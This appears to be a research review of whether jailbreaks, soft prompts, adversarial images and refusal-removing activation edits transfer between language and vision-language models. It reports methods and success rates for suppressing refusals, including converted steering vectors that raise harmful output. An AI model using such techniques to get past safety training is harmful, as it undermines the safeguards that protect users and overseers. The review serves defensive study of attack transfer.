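Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, to sort small colour pictures into ten categories. All ten used the same training pictures and differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. Each reached about 95% accuracy.

Each attack was a single fixed change meant to make a network classify pictures from one category as another. The researchers added the change either to the pixels or to the activations at the first, fifth, seventh or ninth layer. They counted an attack as successful only if the network chose the intended wrong category, so a change that merely disrupted the network would usually fail.

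The changes to pixels worked almost as well on the target networks as on the source. The changes to activations worked equally well on the source but rarely on a target. Different random seeds are therefore enough to stop most activation edits from transferring, even between networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy.

The first layer was a partial exception, because some edits there had a moderate effect on other networks. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' activations have not diverged far by then. Another likely reason is that early layers of an image network keep the picture's layout. In all ten networks, the top left corner of the first layer's activations corresponds to the top left corner of the picture, so the networks share part of their coordinates.

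Edits that had to work on three, five or seven networks at once transferred no better to the remaining networks, even though such edits might be expected to exploit something that all the networks have in common. The two-network argument could explain this. Suppose that seven networks have readouts at right angles to each other. A vector that points equally along all seven has a cosine of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with each readout, so it has 38% of the greatest possible effect on each network. The readout of an eighth network points in yet another direction, and its cosine with the vector is still likely to be close to zero.

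### Soft prompts on eight language models

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. They chose eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and grouped them by embedding size: two with 2,048 numbers, three with 4,096 and three with 5,120. They optimised a universal soft prompt on one model, then placed the same vectors before the prompts of the other models in its group. The groups allow 14 combinations of source and target. They repeated the optimisation on each source model with five random seeds.

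The researchers measured harm in two ways, using requests left out of the optimisation. They measured the probability that the model assigned to a prewritten harmful answer. They also had GPT-4.1-mini score the model's own answer from 1 to 5 for how much harmful help it gave, and compared this with the score without the soft prompt. The two measures can give different results, because some soft prompts that worked on their source model led to harmful answers worded differently from the prewritten ones.

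The soft prompts were "overwhelmingly ineffective" on the target models and mostly did not increase harmful output. They enter a model before its first layer, but they did not show even the partial transfer that Gupta and colleagues saw at the first layer of the classifiers. Embeddings don't have a layout that is shared between models, as pictures do. Their typical length can also differ between models, so a soft prompt from one may be too strong or too weak for another.

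The main weakness of this experiment is that the attacks were unstable even on their source models. The same procedure could produce a strong soft prompt with one random seed and a weak one with another. If a soft prompt fails on its source model, its failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this instability limits their conclusions about language models. The soft prompts that did work on their source models are better evidence, and they also failed on the target models.

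Gupta and colleagues also did not run a matching test with text attacks. They instead cite the text attacks of Zou and colleagues, which had different targets, so the comparison does not show that text attacks would have transferred among these eight models.

### Fine-tuned versions of one model

Gupta and colleagues then repeated the soft-prompt attacks on 13 closely related models. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three public datasets, for up to 800 steps, and saved a copy of the weights every 200 steps. This time the soft prompts consistently transferred, between copies from the same training run and between copies trained on different datasets. Many were as successful on the target model as on the source model, for which they were optimized.

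In this case, the attacks' success on their source models varied just as strongly with the random seed, yet the soft prompts transferred. This instability alone therefore can't explain why soft prompts failed to transfer between unrelated models.

An edit made on a popular open model may therefore work on many fine-tuned versions of it. It is unclear how much fine-tuning would prevent this, because 800 steps is a short training run. Nguyen and colleagues found that training aimed at refusal can move the refusal direction, so that kind of training could have a larger effect.

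An older result seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported high transfer of unchanged vectors between some open models. Shared ancestry may also explain part of this result, because the only pair with high scores in both directions was Llama 2 and Vicuna, which come from the same base model. In addition, the scoring counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even gibberish.

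### Why cosine similarity separates the two cases and CKA does not

To find out why soft prompts transferred in one experiment and not in the other, Gupta and colleagues compared the models' activations on 100 web texts. They used CKA and cosine similarity, which they averaged over the texts.

| Pair of models | Average cosine similarity | CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Consistent |
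| Separately developed models | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost none |

Only cosine similarity separates the two kinds of pair clearly. CKA ignores rotation, because it depends only on inner products within each model.

The formula that Gupta and colleagues give is

CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) · Tr(LL))

where the matrix K holds the inner products between the first model's activations for every pair of texts, L holds the same for the second model, and Tr stands for the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, K and L are identical and CKA takes its maximum value of 1.

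Two models can have a cosine similarity of 0 and a CKA of 1. Suppose model A's activations for two texts are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and model B's are the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The cosine between the two models' activations is 0 for both texts. CKA is 1 because the inner products within each model are the same. In both models, they are 4 for the first text with itself, 1 for the second with itself and 0 between the two. Adding the vector (1, 0) to an activation in model A moves it in the direction of the first text. In model B, adding the same vector moves the activation directly away from the direction of the second text, with no component along the first.

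The CKA scores between unrelated models may also be high because the activations were not centred. CKA normally subtracts each model's average activation before the comparison, but the formula above omits this step. Without it, a large component shared by all of a model's activations can dominate the inner products. When this happens in both models, they will score close to 1 even if they arrange the texts quite differently. If Gupta and colleagues also left centring out of their calculations, a score of 0.99 is weak evidence that two unrelated models have much in common.

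Cosine similarity has the same kind of problem. Two fine-tuned versions of one model could score above 0.9 because they share a large average activation, yet differ in the smaller components that affect refusal. The score also compares activations on ordinary web text rather than on harmful requests. Based on the two-network argument, a more specific measure for edits to refusal would be the cosine between the two models' refusal directions.

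It is also unclear how well cosine similarity predicts transfer in general. The language models fall into two groups, with scores either above 0.9 or below 0.05, and knowing which models share an ancestor would have predicted the results equally well. The experiment doesn't show whether an attack would transfer at a score of 0.5, or at what score transfer stops. Gupta and colleagues describe both scores as heuristics and say that neither is proven sufficient to predict whether an attack will transfer.

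Some separate evidence suggests that mismatched coordinates are a large part of the problem. *Atlas-Alignment* reports that concept-steering vectors kept much of their effect after a fitted rotation converted them for another model.

 
*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) puts the average loss at 5.6 points on its measure of steering, compared with vectors made directly on the second model.

### A refusal direction from a diffusion model

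Soft prompts change a model's embeddings, while *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an edit to activations transfers to other models. The source model was LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model. It starts with blanks in place of an answer and fills them in over several passes, using the whole text at each pass. Llama 3 and most other language models instead write one token at a time.

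Shnaidman and colleagues found a refusal direction in LLaDA by comparing its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for ordinary language models. Removing the direction stopped most of LLaDA's refusals. A direction calculated from English prompts also worked on Chinese prompts, and vice versa.

They then removed the same direction from the activations of Llama 3 8B. This did not measurably change how often the model refused or how often a separate classifier judged its answers safe. Llama 3 is probably not resistant to this kind of edit in general, because Arditi and colleagues had largely stopped refusals in Llama 3 models by removing directions found in those models.

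Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that refusal directions depend on a model's architecture. Their test can't establish this, because LLaDA and Llama 3 8B also come from different developers and separate training runs. Under the two-network argument, the edit should also fail between two separately trained models with identical architectures, because removing an unrelated direction barely narrows the gap between refused and answered prompts. Testing LLaDA's direction on an unrelated diffusion model would help separate the two explanations. The published result covers transfer only one way between one pair of models, so it adds only modestly to the evidence from soft prompts.

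### When text jailbreaks transfer

Text avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates because each model converts the words into its own coordinates. Transfer then depends on whether the two models respond similarly to the text, and often they do not.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether text-only attacks transfer between 16 vision-language models (VLMs) built on Gemma, Mistral or Llama language models. They optimised each attack on two VLMs and tried it on the other 14. Every attack transferred to some of them, but the success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% on some targets to 100% on others. Transfer seemed stronger between VLMs whose language models came from the same family. These VLMs may be easier to jailbreak than ordinary chat models, because earlier work cited by Gupta and colleagues suggests that turning a language model into a VLM can undo its safety training.

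Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for factors that predict when text jailbreaks will transfer between models. They studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, all from 2024 or earlier, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The researchers defined a prompt's strength as its average score on the source model, and counted the prompt as a success on the target model if any of the ten answers scored at least 0.5.

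Prompts that were stronger on the source model were more likely to succeed on the target, and this relationship was clearer when the two models were similar. Angell and colleagues paired prompts that succeeded on the target with prompts that failed, and measured how often the successful prompt was also the stronger one on the source. A score of 0.5 would mean that strength on the source did not predict success on the target. No pair of highly similar models had a low score. Scores for less similar pairs varied widely, and some were also high. Similarity and score were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

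This measure shows which prompts are likely to transfer but not how many do. A model that refuses nearly everything can still have a high value if the few prompts that succeed on it are among the strongest on the source model. Angell and colleagues may also overstate the link between similarity and transfer, because they compared activations at the network depth that best predicted transfer.

Angell and colleagues measure similarity as the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common for a set of harmless prompts. Like CKA, this measure is unaffected by rotation. Gupta and colleagues also report that attacks transfer between similar models, but they mean a different kind of similarity. For text attacks, it seems to help if the same prompts are close together in both models, even if the models' coordinates differ. For an edit to transfer without conversion, the coordinates must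 also match, at least along the directions that matter for refusal.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether making models more similar would increase transfer. In three pairs, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless prompts. The models' activations became more similar, in one case rising from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and jailbreaks from the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not show that the change in activations caused the increase in transfer, because imitation also makes the models' answers more alike.

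In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) connect text attacks to the refusal direction. They studied suffixes, the nonsensical strings that some attacks append to a request. For each request and suffix pair, they measured how far the request's activation extends along the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes it back, and how far the suffix moves it at right angles to that direction.

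Most of their data concern universality, where a suffix works on new requests to the same model. They tested transfer between only two small models from 2024, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes from Llama worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Because so few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama, none of the three quantities had a statistically significant effect in that direction.

For transfer from Llama to Qwen, all three quantities were associated with success. With the other quantities at their average, an increase of one standard deviation in the push against the refusal direction was associated with about three times the odds of success. The same increase in movement at right angles to that direction was associated with about two and a half times the odds. The odds fell by about three-quarters for each standard deviation that a request extended further along the refusal direction.

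Ball and colleagues found a similar pattern for suffixes made and tested on Qwen alone. This suggests that suffixes from another model work in much the same way as those made for the target, partly by moving the target's activations away from its own refusal direction. A vector in the source model's coordinates could move them that way only by chance. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction also has an effect, which suggests that suffixes do more than suppress a single refusal direction.

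## Do adversarial images transfer between vision-language models?

Any vision-language model (VLM) accepts the same picture file, but most open VLMs have their own projector to turn it into vectors for the language model. Gupta and colleagues therefore expect an image made to attack one VLM to fail on others, just as edits to one model's embeddings usually fail on other models.

The two-network argument alone does not predict this failure, because both VLMs receive the same pixels. An adversarial image fails to transfer only if the VLMs respond to it differently.

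An adversarial image can fail to transfer between two vision-language models (VLMs) even if they agree about every ordinary picture. Suppose both VLMs use an image encoder that produces two numbers, which are equal for all ordinary pictures. The first VLM's projector passes only the first number to the language model, and the second VLM's passes only the second number. Both VLMs give the same answers about ordinary pictures. An attacker with access only to the first VLM may make a picture that raises the first number without changing the second, and this picture will have no effect on the second VLM. A picture that raised both numbers would affect both VLMs, but it would work no better on the first one, so the attacker's search wouldn't favor it.

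### A test on more than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested image transfer on more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. Most belonged to the Prismatic family, which combines several image encoders with several language models, so they could check whether sharing a component made transfer more likely. Claude 3 Opus scored each answer for how much it would help someone with a harmful aim.

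Images made to attack a single VLM did not transfer to other VLMs, regardless of the starting picture, the set of harmful requests, or whether the language model inside the VLM had received safety training. The images failed even though the VLMs were lightly defended, because their developers had done no further safety training after connecting the image encoder.

Schaeffer and colleagues then made images to attack eight VLMs at once, because earlier work on other kinds of model had found that this can improve transfer. They tried three different groups of eight. Each image worked on all eight VLMs in its group, including on requests left out of the optimisation, but failed on every VLM outside the group. Attacking eight VLMs took about as many optimisation steps as attacking one.

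They suggest that images may fail to transfer because an attacker has too many pictures to choose from. If an attacker adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 to a prompt, the number of possible additions has about 100 digits. The number of possible pictures at the size they used, 512 by 512 pixels, has nearly two million digits. With that much choice, a search may find a picture that exploits a separate quirk in each of the eight VLMs, without finding any weakness that VLMs in general share. This would also explain why attacking eight VLMs at once was no harder than attacking one.

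Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that image jailbreaks can transfer. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks and acknowledge that other ways of making the images might have given different results.

### Transfer between near-copies

To find out whether images could transfer at all, Schaeffer and colleagues tested VLMs that were almost identical. Four of them started from the same weights, including those of the untrained projector. One was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus one or two more. An image made on the first VLM raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with a score of about 87.5% on the first VLM itself.

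Transfer also faded as a VLM continued to train. The researchers made an image on a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tested it on copies of the same VLM that had trained for longer. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

A change in the order of training stopped transfer altogether. In what Schaeffer and colleagues call one-stage training, developers train the projector and the language model together from the start. In two-stage training, developers first train the projector while keeping the language model fixed, and then train both. An image made on a one-stage VLM had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, even though both started from identical weights. The extra stage changes the projector before joint training begins. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the connection between the image encoder and the language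 model is probably critical to whether an image transfers.

The last experiment used nine of these near-copies. For each target, the researchers made an image to attack the other eight. These images transferred to the one-stage targets with scores close to the maximum, but the image made to attack the eight one-stage VLMs did not work on the two-stage VLM.

An ensemble of eight therefore helped only when its members closely resembled the target. Soft prompts similarly transferred between fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model. An outsider attacking a hosted VLM is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it. The risk is greater for a company that makes small changes to a popular open VLM, because attackers can download the original and other versions of it. But Schaeffer and colleagues have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so such a company can't use their results to work out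 how much it would have to change the model to prevent transfer.

### Is the projector responsible?

Gupta and colleagues ran two tests that help explain these failures. The first, described earlier, tried text attacks on VLMs from the same Prismatic family. Text made on two VLMs often worked on others, while images made on eight did not, so these VLMs do not resist every kind of transferred attack.

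The text attacks don't show whether the projector is the cause. Text bypasses the projector, but it also gives an attacker far fewer options than an image does, so either difference could explain the result. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference to whether the text transferred, which is unsurprising because the VLMs received no images in this test.

The second test distinguishes better between the explanations. Gupta and colleagues left the picture unchanged and optimised the vectors that enter the language model after the projector. These attacks transferred to other VLMs, whereas ordinary image attacks had not, even though they gave the attacker at least as much freedom as a picture does. In a VLM with 576 image patches and 4,096 numbers per patch, an attacker can change about 2.4 million numbers after the projector, compared with 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 pixel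 picture. Too much freedom therefore can't be the whole reason the image attacks failed to transfer.

The similarity between VLMs at different stages also points to the projector. Gupta and colleagues gave the VLMs 100 small photographs and compared their vectors for each one. No two VLMs had similar vectors just after the projector, but by the last layer, VLMs built on the same language model had highly similar ones. The projectors seem to represent the same picture differently, and the language models then make these representations more similar. An attacker who places vectors after the projector avoids the stage where the VLMs differ most.

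This explanation probably applies only to VLMs whose language models have a common origin. Vectors placed after the projector are much like a soft prompt, and soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between separately developed language models. The test also isn't a practical attack on a hosted VLM, because outsiders can't insert vectors into the model and there may be no image that produces those vectors.

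The later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that the same change to an image produces vectors at right angles in different VLMs. It also reports that image jailbreaks transferred once the researchers aligned the VLMs' representations. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between similarity and transfer, because the researchers changed the alignment themselves.

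### Models without a projector

Some VLMs, such as Meta's Chameleon, have no projector. Chameleon converts a picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them together with text tokens. Meta trained it on pictures and text from the beginning, an approach called early fusion. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) made images to attack the 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon. They then tried the images on the 30-billion-parameter version and on LLaVA-1.6, which does have a projector. They also tested three text attacks made on the smaller Chameleon. The table gives the success rates on 80 harmful requests.

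| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Success on Chameleon-30B | Success on LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.8% |
| Images | 0% | 10.0% |
| Text | 2.5% to 6.3% | 7.5% to 41.3% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the images added 1.2 percentage points, or one more request out of 80. The best text attack added 32.5 points, but another did slightly worse than no attack, so text attacks did not transfer reliably either.

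The result for the larger Chameleon is weak evidence about images in particular, because the model refused, even without an attack, 98.8% of the requests, and text attacks also had little effect on it. Rando and colleagues note that the Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too.

Some of the images may not have worked even on unmodified Chameleon, the source model, and images that fail there can't be used to test whether attacks transfer. Chameleon converts pictures into tokens, which makes optimisation difficult, so the researchers replaced this step with an approximation. In tests with one image per request, the two kinds of image succeeded on about 70% of requests with the approximation in place. When the researchers restored the normal step, the rate fell to 47.5% for one kind and 0% for the other.

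Even so, images of the first kind could work on the unmodified Chameleon-7B, and images made the same way did not transfer, so the projector can't be the only obstacle. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models also represent images too differently for attacks to transfer, but they tested no early-fusion models. This gap matters because both papers describe early fusion as the approach that leading commercial models use or are moving towards.

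### Images that did transfer

Several papers report transferable adversarial images, but not all of them contradict Schaeffer and colleagues. In 2024, Niu, Ren and colleagues reported image jailbreaks that worked on open VLMs they had not been made for. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this result because Niu's team counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense, and gave no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the paper's example requests without an image, they got almost the same answer as the paper had reported.

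Schaeffer and colleagues list four earlier papers with successful transfer, including the one by Niu's team. In the other three, the attacker had a different goal, which was at least partly to make a VLM misclassify a picture or produce a particular output. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2025), by Hu, Yu and colleagues, reports transfer to VLMs whose internals they could not see. Gupta and colleagues make a similar distinction here, classing the paper's attacks as targeted (each aims at one chosen result) rather than universal.

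A misreading may transfer more easily because VLMs learn to recognise many of the same things. A picture that an encoder mistakes for a dog may lead several VLMs to describe a dog, which is like raising both numbers at once in the earlier example. But ordinary pictures don't carry an instruction to stop refusing, so VLMs have no common way to represent one, and an attacker may have to rely on quirks of a particular model. The attack's goal doesn't explain every case, however, because Schaeffer and colleagues also list an attack that aimed at a chosen output and did not transfer.

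Making a VLM misread an image can also help jailbreak it. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024) made VLMs treat a harmless-looking picture as one of something dangerous, then asked about it in innocent-sounding words. They report a high success rate on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 with access only to the image encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues list the same publicly available version of CLIP as the encoder for both models.

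Schaeffer and colleagues' images may have failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder because they fitted each image to an entire VLM, so its success could depend on that VLM's projector. Shayegani and colleagues fitted theirs only to the encoder, so that the encoder's output resembled its output for a picture of the dangerous object. Any projector trained to work with that encoder should pass on roughly the same meaning, so attacks that rely on what a picture appears to show can transfer between VLMs that share an encoder. Developers who use a public encoder without changing it are therefore more exposed to these attacks than those who keep their encoder private.

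The attack by Shayegani and colleagues is also less general than a universal jailbreak. Its picture supplies the dangerous subject that the written request omits, so each subject needs its own picture. The VLM may answer because it fails to detect that the request is harmful, rather than because the picture has disabled its refusals.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that adversarial images can transfer between VLMs. Cui, Li and colleagues report that a single image made on one open VLM raised the average jailbreak success rate on five others from 6% to 52% for one set of harmful requests. Three of the five belonged to unrelated model families, so shared components probably don't explain the result. Two earlier kinds of image attack left the average at about 5%, consistent with Schaeffer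 and colleagues' earlier findings.

Some of the increase came from wording that Cui and colleagues added to the requests. On LLaVA-1.6, this wording alone succeeded 91% of the time, and the image added less than two percentage points. The image had a much larger effect on three other VLMs, where the average success rate was 4% with the wording alone and 46% with the image.

Cui and colleagues attribute the transfer to letter-like patterns in the image. Many VLMs learn to read text in pictures, so they may respond to such patterns in similar ways. The result also supports the suggestion by Schaeffer and colleagues that their own images failed to transfer partly because of the method used to make them. Transfer is harder between models with different projectors, but still possible.

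The evidence for commercial models is weaker. Cui and colleagues tried their attack on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, using a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones. The average success rate rose from 20% to 32%, but the added wording may account for part of the increase. All three were small models, and their developers have since released much more capable ones.

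Schaeffer, Rando, Gupta, Cui and their colleagues tested no models released in 2026. *One Attack to Fool Them All*, a preprint from September 2026, claims highly transferable attacks on frontier multimodal models. The claim bears on jailbreaks only if the images make models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. If the images only make models misdescribe a picture, they would be more evidence of a kind of transfer that earlier papers had already reported.

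## Can an edit be translated from one model's activations to another's?

Edits copied unchanged between separately developed language models mostly fail. Several papers report that steering vectors can carry over between such models, but these studies convert the vectors first. Both results would make sense if the models represent similar concepts in different coordinates.

### Fitting a map between two models

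Researchers call the conversion an activation map. To fit one, they run the same prompts through both models and record the activations. They then look for the function M that best predicts the second model's activations from the first's. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, by Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), does this by minimising the average squared error:

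average over prompts of |M(a) − b|²

Here a and b are the two models' activations for the same prompt.

Suppose that activations are two-dimensional and that model B's are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. A's activations for two prompts are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and B's for the same prompts are (0, 2) and (−1, 0). These four vectors determine the rotation. If the step from A's average answered prompt to its average refused one is (3, 4), as in the earlier example of ablation, the rotation converts it to (−4, 3), which is B's own refusal step. The unconverted step (3, 4) is at right angles to B's refusal step, because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The inverse rotation, from (x, y) to (y, −x), turns (−4, 3) back into (3, 4).

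Fitting a matrix that converts one real model's activations to another's takes a lot of data. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 17 million entries, and each prompt supplies only 4,096 equations. With fewer than 4,096 prompts, many matrices can fit the recorded activations perfectly but give different results for other activations. A good fit is therefore weak evidence unless the matrix also works on prompts that the researchers did not use to fit it.

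### Converted vectors for eleven concepts

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted matrices between three older chat models (Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They used the matrices to convert steering vectors from one model to another for eleven concepts, including harmfulness, fairness and happiness. For seven of the concepts, they gave the models questions with two possible answers and measured the probability of the answer that matched the concept.

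Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have activations of the same width, so Huang and colleagues could also try vectors without converting them. The table shows the results of steering Llama 2 towards three of the concepts.

| Concept | No vector | Llama 3.1's vector, unconverted | Llama 3.1's vector, converted | Llama 2's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 63.8% | 56.0% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
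| Survival instinct | 33.9% | 28.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Refusal | 74.2% | 44.6% | 88.5% | 88.7% |

For all three concepts, the unconverted vector lowered the probability it should have raised, while the converted vector worked as well as Llama 2's own. Vectors converted with a random matrix mostly gave results near the 50% expected from guessing.

The close match with Llama 2's own vectors is weak evidence that the models are similar, because Huang and colleagues fitted each matrix on the same texts they had used to calculate the steering vector. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, a matrix can usually reproduce Llama 2's activations for those texts exactly. A steering vector made by averaging differences between the activations would then convert into exactly Llama 2's own vector, even if the two models had nothing in common.

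The refusal result also comes from having the models choose between two written answers. When the models wrote their own answers, GPT-4o mini rated how well each matched the concept on a scale from 0 to 10. Llama 2's answers scored 2.1 for refusal with or without steering by its own refusal vector.

A harder test used a matrix fitted on texts about a different concept. Without steering, a classifier judged between 0% and 4% of the three models' answers harmful. Harmfulness vectors translated with a matrix fitted on texts about harmfulness raised this to between 88% and 98%. With a matrix fitted on texts about another concept, the rate ranged from 32% to 94% across the six pairs and averaged 51%. The models seem to share some structure that extends beyond the texts used for fitting, but about half of the effect depended on fitting the matrix on texts about harmfulness.

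Huang and colleagues also report that a small model's vector can control a larger model. Qwen2 0.5B's own harmfulness vector made it give harmful answers at most 54% of the time, while the same vector, converted for Qwen2 7B, made the larger model do so at least 86% of the time. But they had again fitted the matrix using texts about the concept and the larger model's activations on those texts, so much of the converted vector's strength may come from the larger model.

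### Is a rotation enough?

A matrix can stretch and skew activations as well as rotate them. Shang and colleagues had found that a rotation alone makes the vectors from one everyday concept to another point in nearly the same direction in two models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested whether rotated vectors also have the same effect on what a model writes.

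For each word, researchers calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models using the directions for 6,000 words, then used it to convert the directions for 300 other words. The direction for "dog" should also make related words such as "puppy" more likely, so they measured each converted direction's effect on about 2,500 words and compared it with the effect of the second model's own direction for the same word.

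Across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, the rotation gave a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two sets of effects in the middle layers. This was 92% of the 0.85 reached by the best linear map. Rotations fitted on mismatched words scored no better than zero.

Murphy and Brostow trace part of this to the normalisation before each block, which is compatible with rotating the activations or scaling them uniformly, but not with stretching some directions more than others. The angles between vectors are therefore a property of each model and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This doesn't explain why separately trained models have similar angles. They conjecture that the models learn the same relations between concepts because their training data describe the same world.

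Their main tests used single words and base models, which have no refusal training. Each developer trains refusal with its own examples and policies, so models could differ more in how they represent refusal than in how they represent a word like "dog".

### Refusal in 42 pairs of models

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) report that learned maps can carry steering vectors for refusal from one model to another. They also used the maps to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. According to Sudakov and colleagues, each map connected one layer of one model to one layer of the other.

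Choosing which layers to match is difficult when models differ in depth. Command-V, another conversion method, pairs layers at the same relative depth, so the 14th of 28 layers is paired with the 8th of 16. It then fits a linear regression between the activations of each pair. Sudakov and colleagues instead trained a map, MATCHA, that learns how much each layer of one model contributes to predicting each layer of the other. MATCHA drew on a band of neighbouring layers, and restricting it to one layer at a time made its predictions worse.

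The researchers trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They used prompts from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 varied instructions, and no refusal data. On 300 new prompts, they checked whether each predicted activation was closer to the second model's real activation for that prompt than to its activation for any other prompt. This was true for 81% to 85% of the prompts, depending on the relative sizes of the models.

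MATCHA is nonlinear, so unlike a linear map, it converts a vector differently depending on the activation to which the vector is added. For the refusal test, the researchers therefore converted the steered model's current activations into the other model's coordinates and added that model's refusal vector there. They converted the activations back both with and without the added vector, and used the difference as the edit. This removes errors that the map makes even when there is no edit.

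The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled the answers as harmful or not. The attack success rate on three public sets of harmful requests, averaged over the 42 pairs, was 43% for AdvBench, 56% for HarmBench and 49% for JailbreakBench. Sudakov and colleagues treat the rate without steering as a lower bound and the rate with a vector made on the attacked model itself as an upper bound.

The weaker maps in the same experiment suggest that the lower bound on the success rate is close to zero. For each of the seven models, at least one badly converted vector left refusal almost intact, with a success rate of 6% or below on JailbreakBench. It is therefore less likely that MATCHA's vectors worked merely by disrupting the models.

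Success on JailbreakBench ranged from 7% to 85% depending on the pair of models. It averaged 76% when both models were Llamas, 40% when both were Qwens and 45% when they came from different families, so sharing a developer did not guarantee a good conversion. Vectors from Gemma 2 2B succeeded 61% of the time on the other models, but vectors from those models succeeded only 16% of the time on Gemma. The maps into Gemma may be worse, or Gemma may be harder to steer even with its own vector. Comparing each converted vector's success rate with that of the steered model's own vector would help to distinguish these explanations.

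The maps also preserved a vector's direction better than its strength. A vector mapped from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.2-1B succeeded on 90% of HarmBench requests when the researchers retuned its strength for Llama, but on only 32% at the strength that had worked best on Qwen.

Predicting activations more accurately did not necessarily make refusal transfer better. Sudakov and colleagues also tested an ordinary neural network that took all of one model's layers as input, without trying to match individual layers. It predicted activations much less well than MATCHA. Their summary of the refusal results omits this network, but in the results for individual model pairs it averaged a 57% success rate on HarmBench, compared with MATCHA's 56%, and the two were equal on JailbreakBench. An extended version of Command-V, which is linear, averaged 48% on HarmBench. Most of the transfer of refusal therefore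 did not depend on matching layers carefully, though doing so may reveal how two models correspond.

### Conversions that gave weaker results

Conversion can fail even between two models from the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) converted vectors that control the language of a model's output from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. In tests involving Bulgarian and Czech, the smaller model's own vectors were 31% and 42% accurate, while the converted vectors were 1% and 2% accurate.

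Vectors for languages that are more common in web text transferred better, possibly because a map learns little about concepts that rarely appear in the text used to fit it. Refusal could also transfer poorly for this reason, since general text contains few harmful requests. However, MATCHA's results show that a map can sometimes carry refusal without being trained on it.

Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) tested converted vectors on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports its main result as a win rate, which measures how often steering had an effect. The win rate was 71.0% for converted vectors, 68.0% for each model's own vectors and 65.7% for the baseline.

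These results don't establish that converted vectors work better than a model's own. The advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and with only five models the study could have detected only a large difference. A model's own vector improved on the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so there was little steering effect for a conversion to preserve or lose. A win rate also doesn't measure how strongly the vectors changed the output.

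### What conversion offers an attacker

An attacker cannot use these maps against closed models, because fitting a map requires activations from both models. Sudakov and colleagues also had to train a separate map for each pair of models, so a map between two open models would not work for a third, closed model.

Someone with the necessary access to the target model has little reason to convert a refusal vector from another model. They could calculate one from the target's activations, using fewer prompts than Sudakov and colleagues used to fit a map between models. Either way, they would have to adjust the vector's strength on the target. Conversion would save work only for an edit that is hard to make but easy to convert, and refusal vectors are easy to make.

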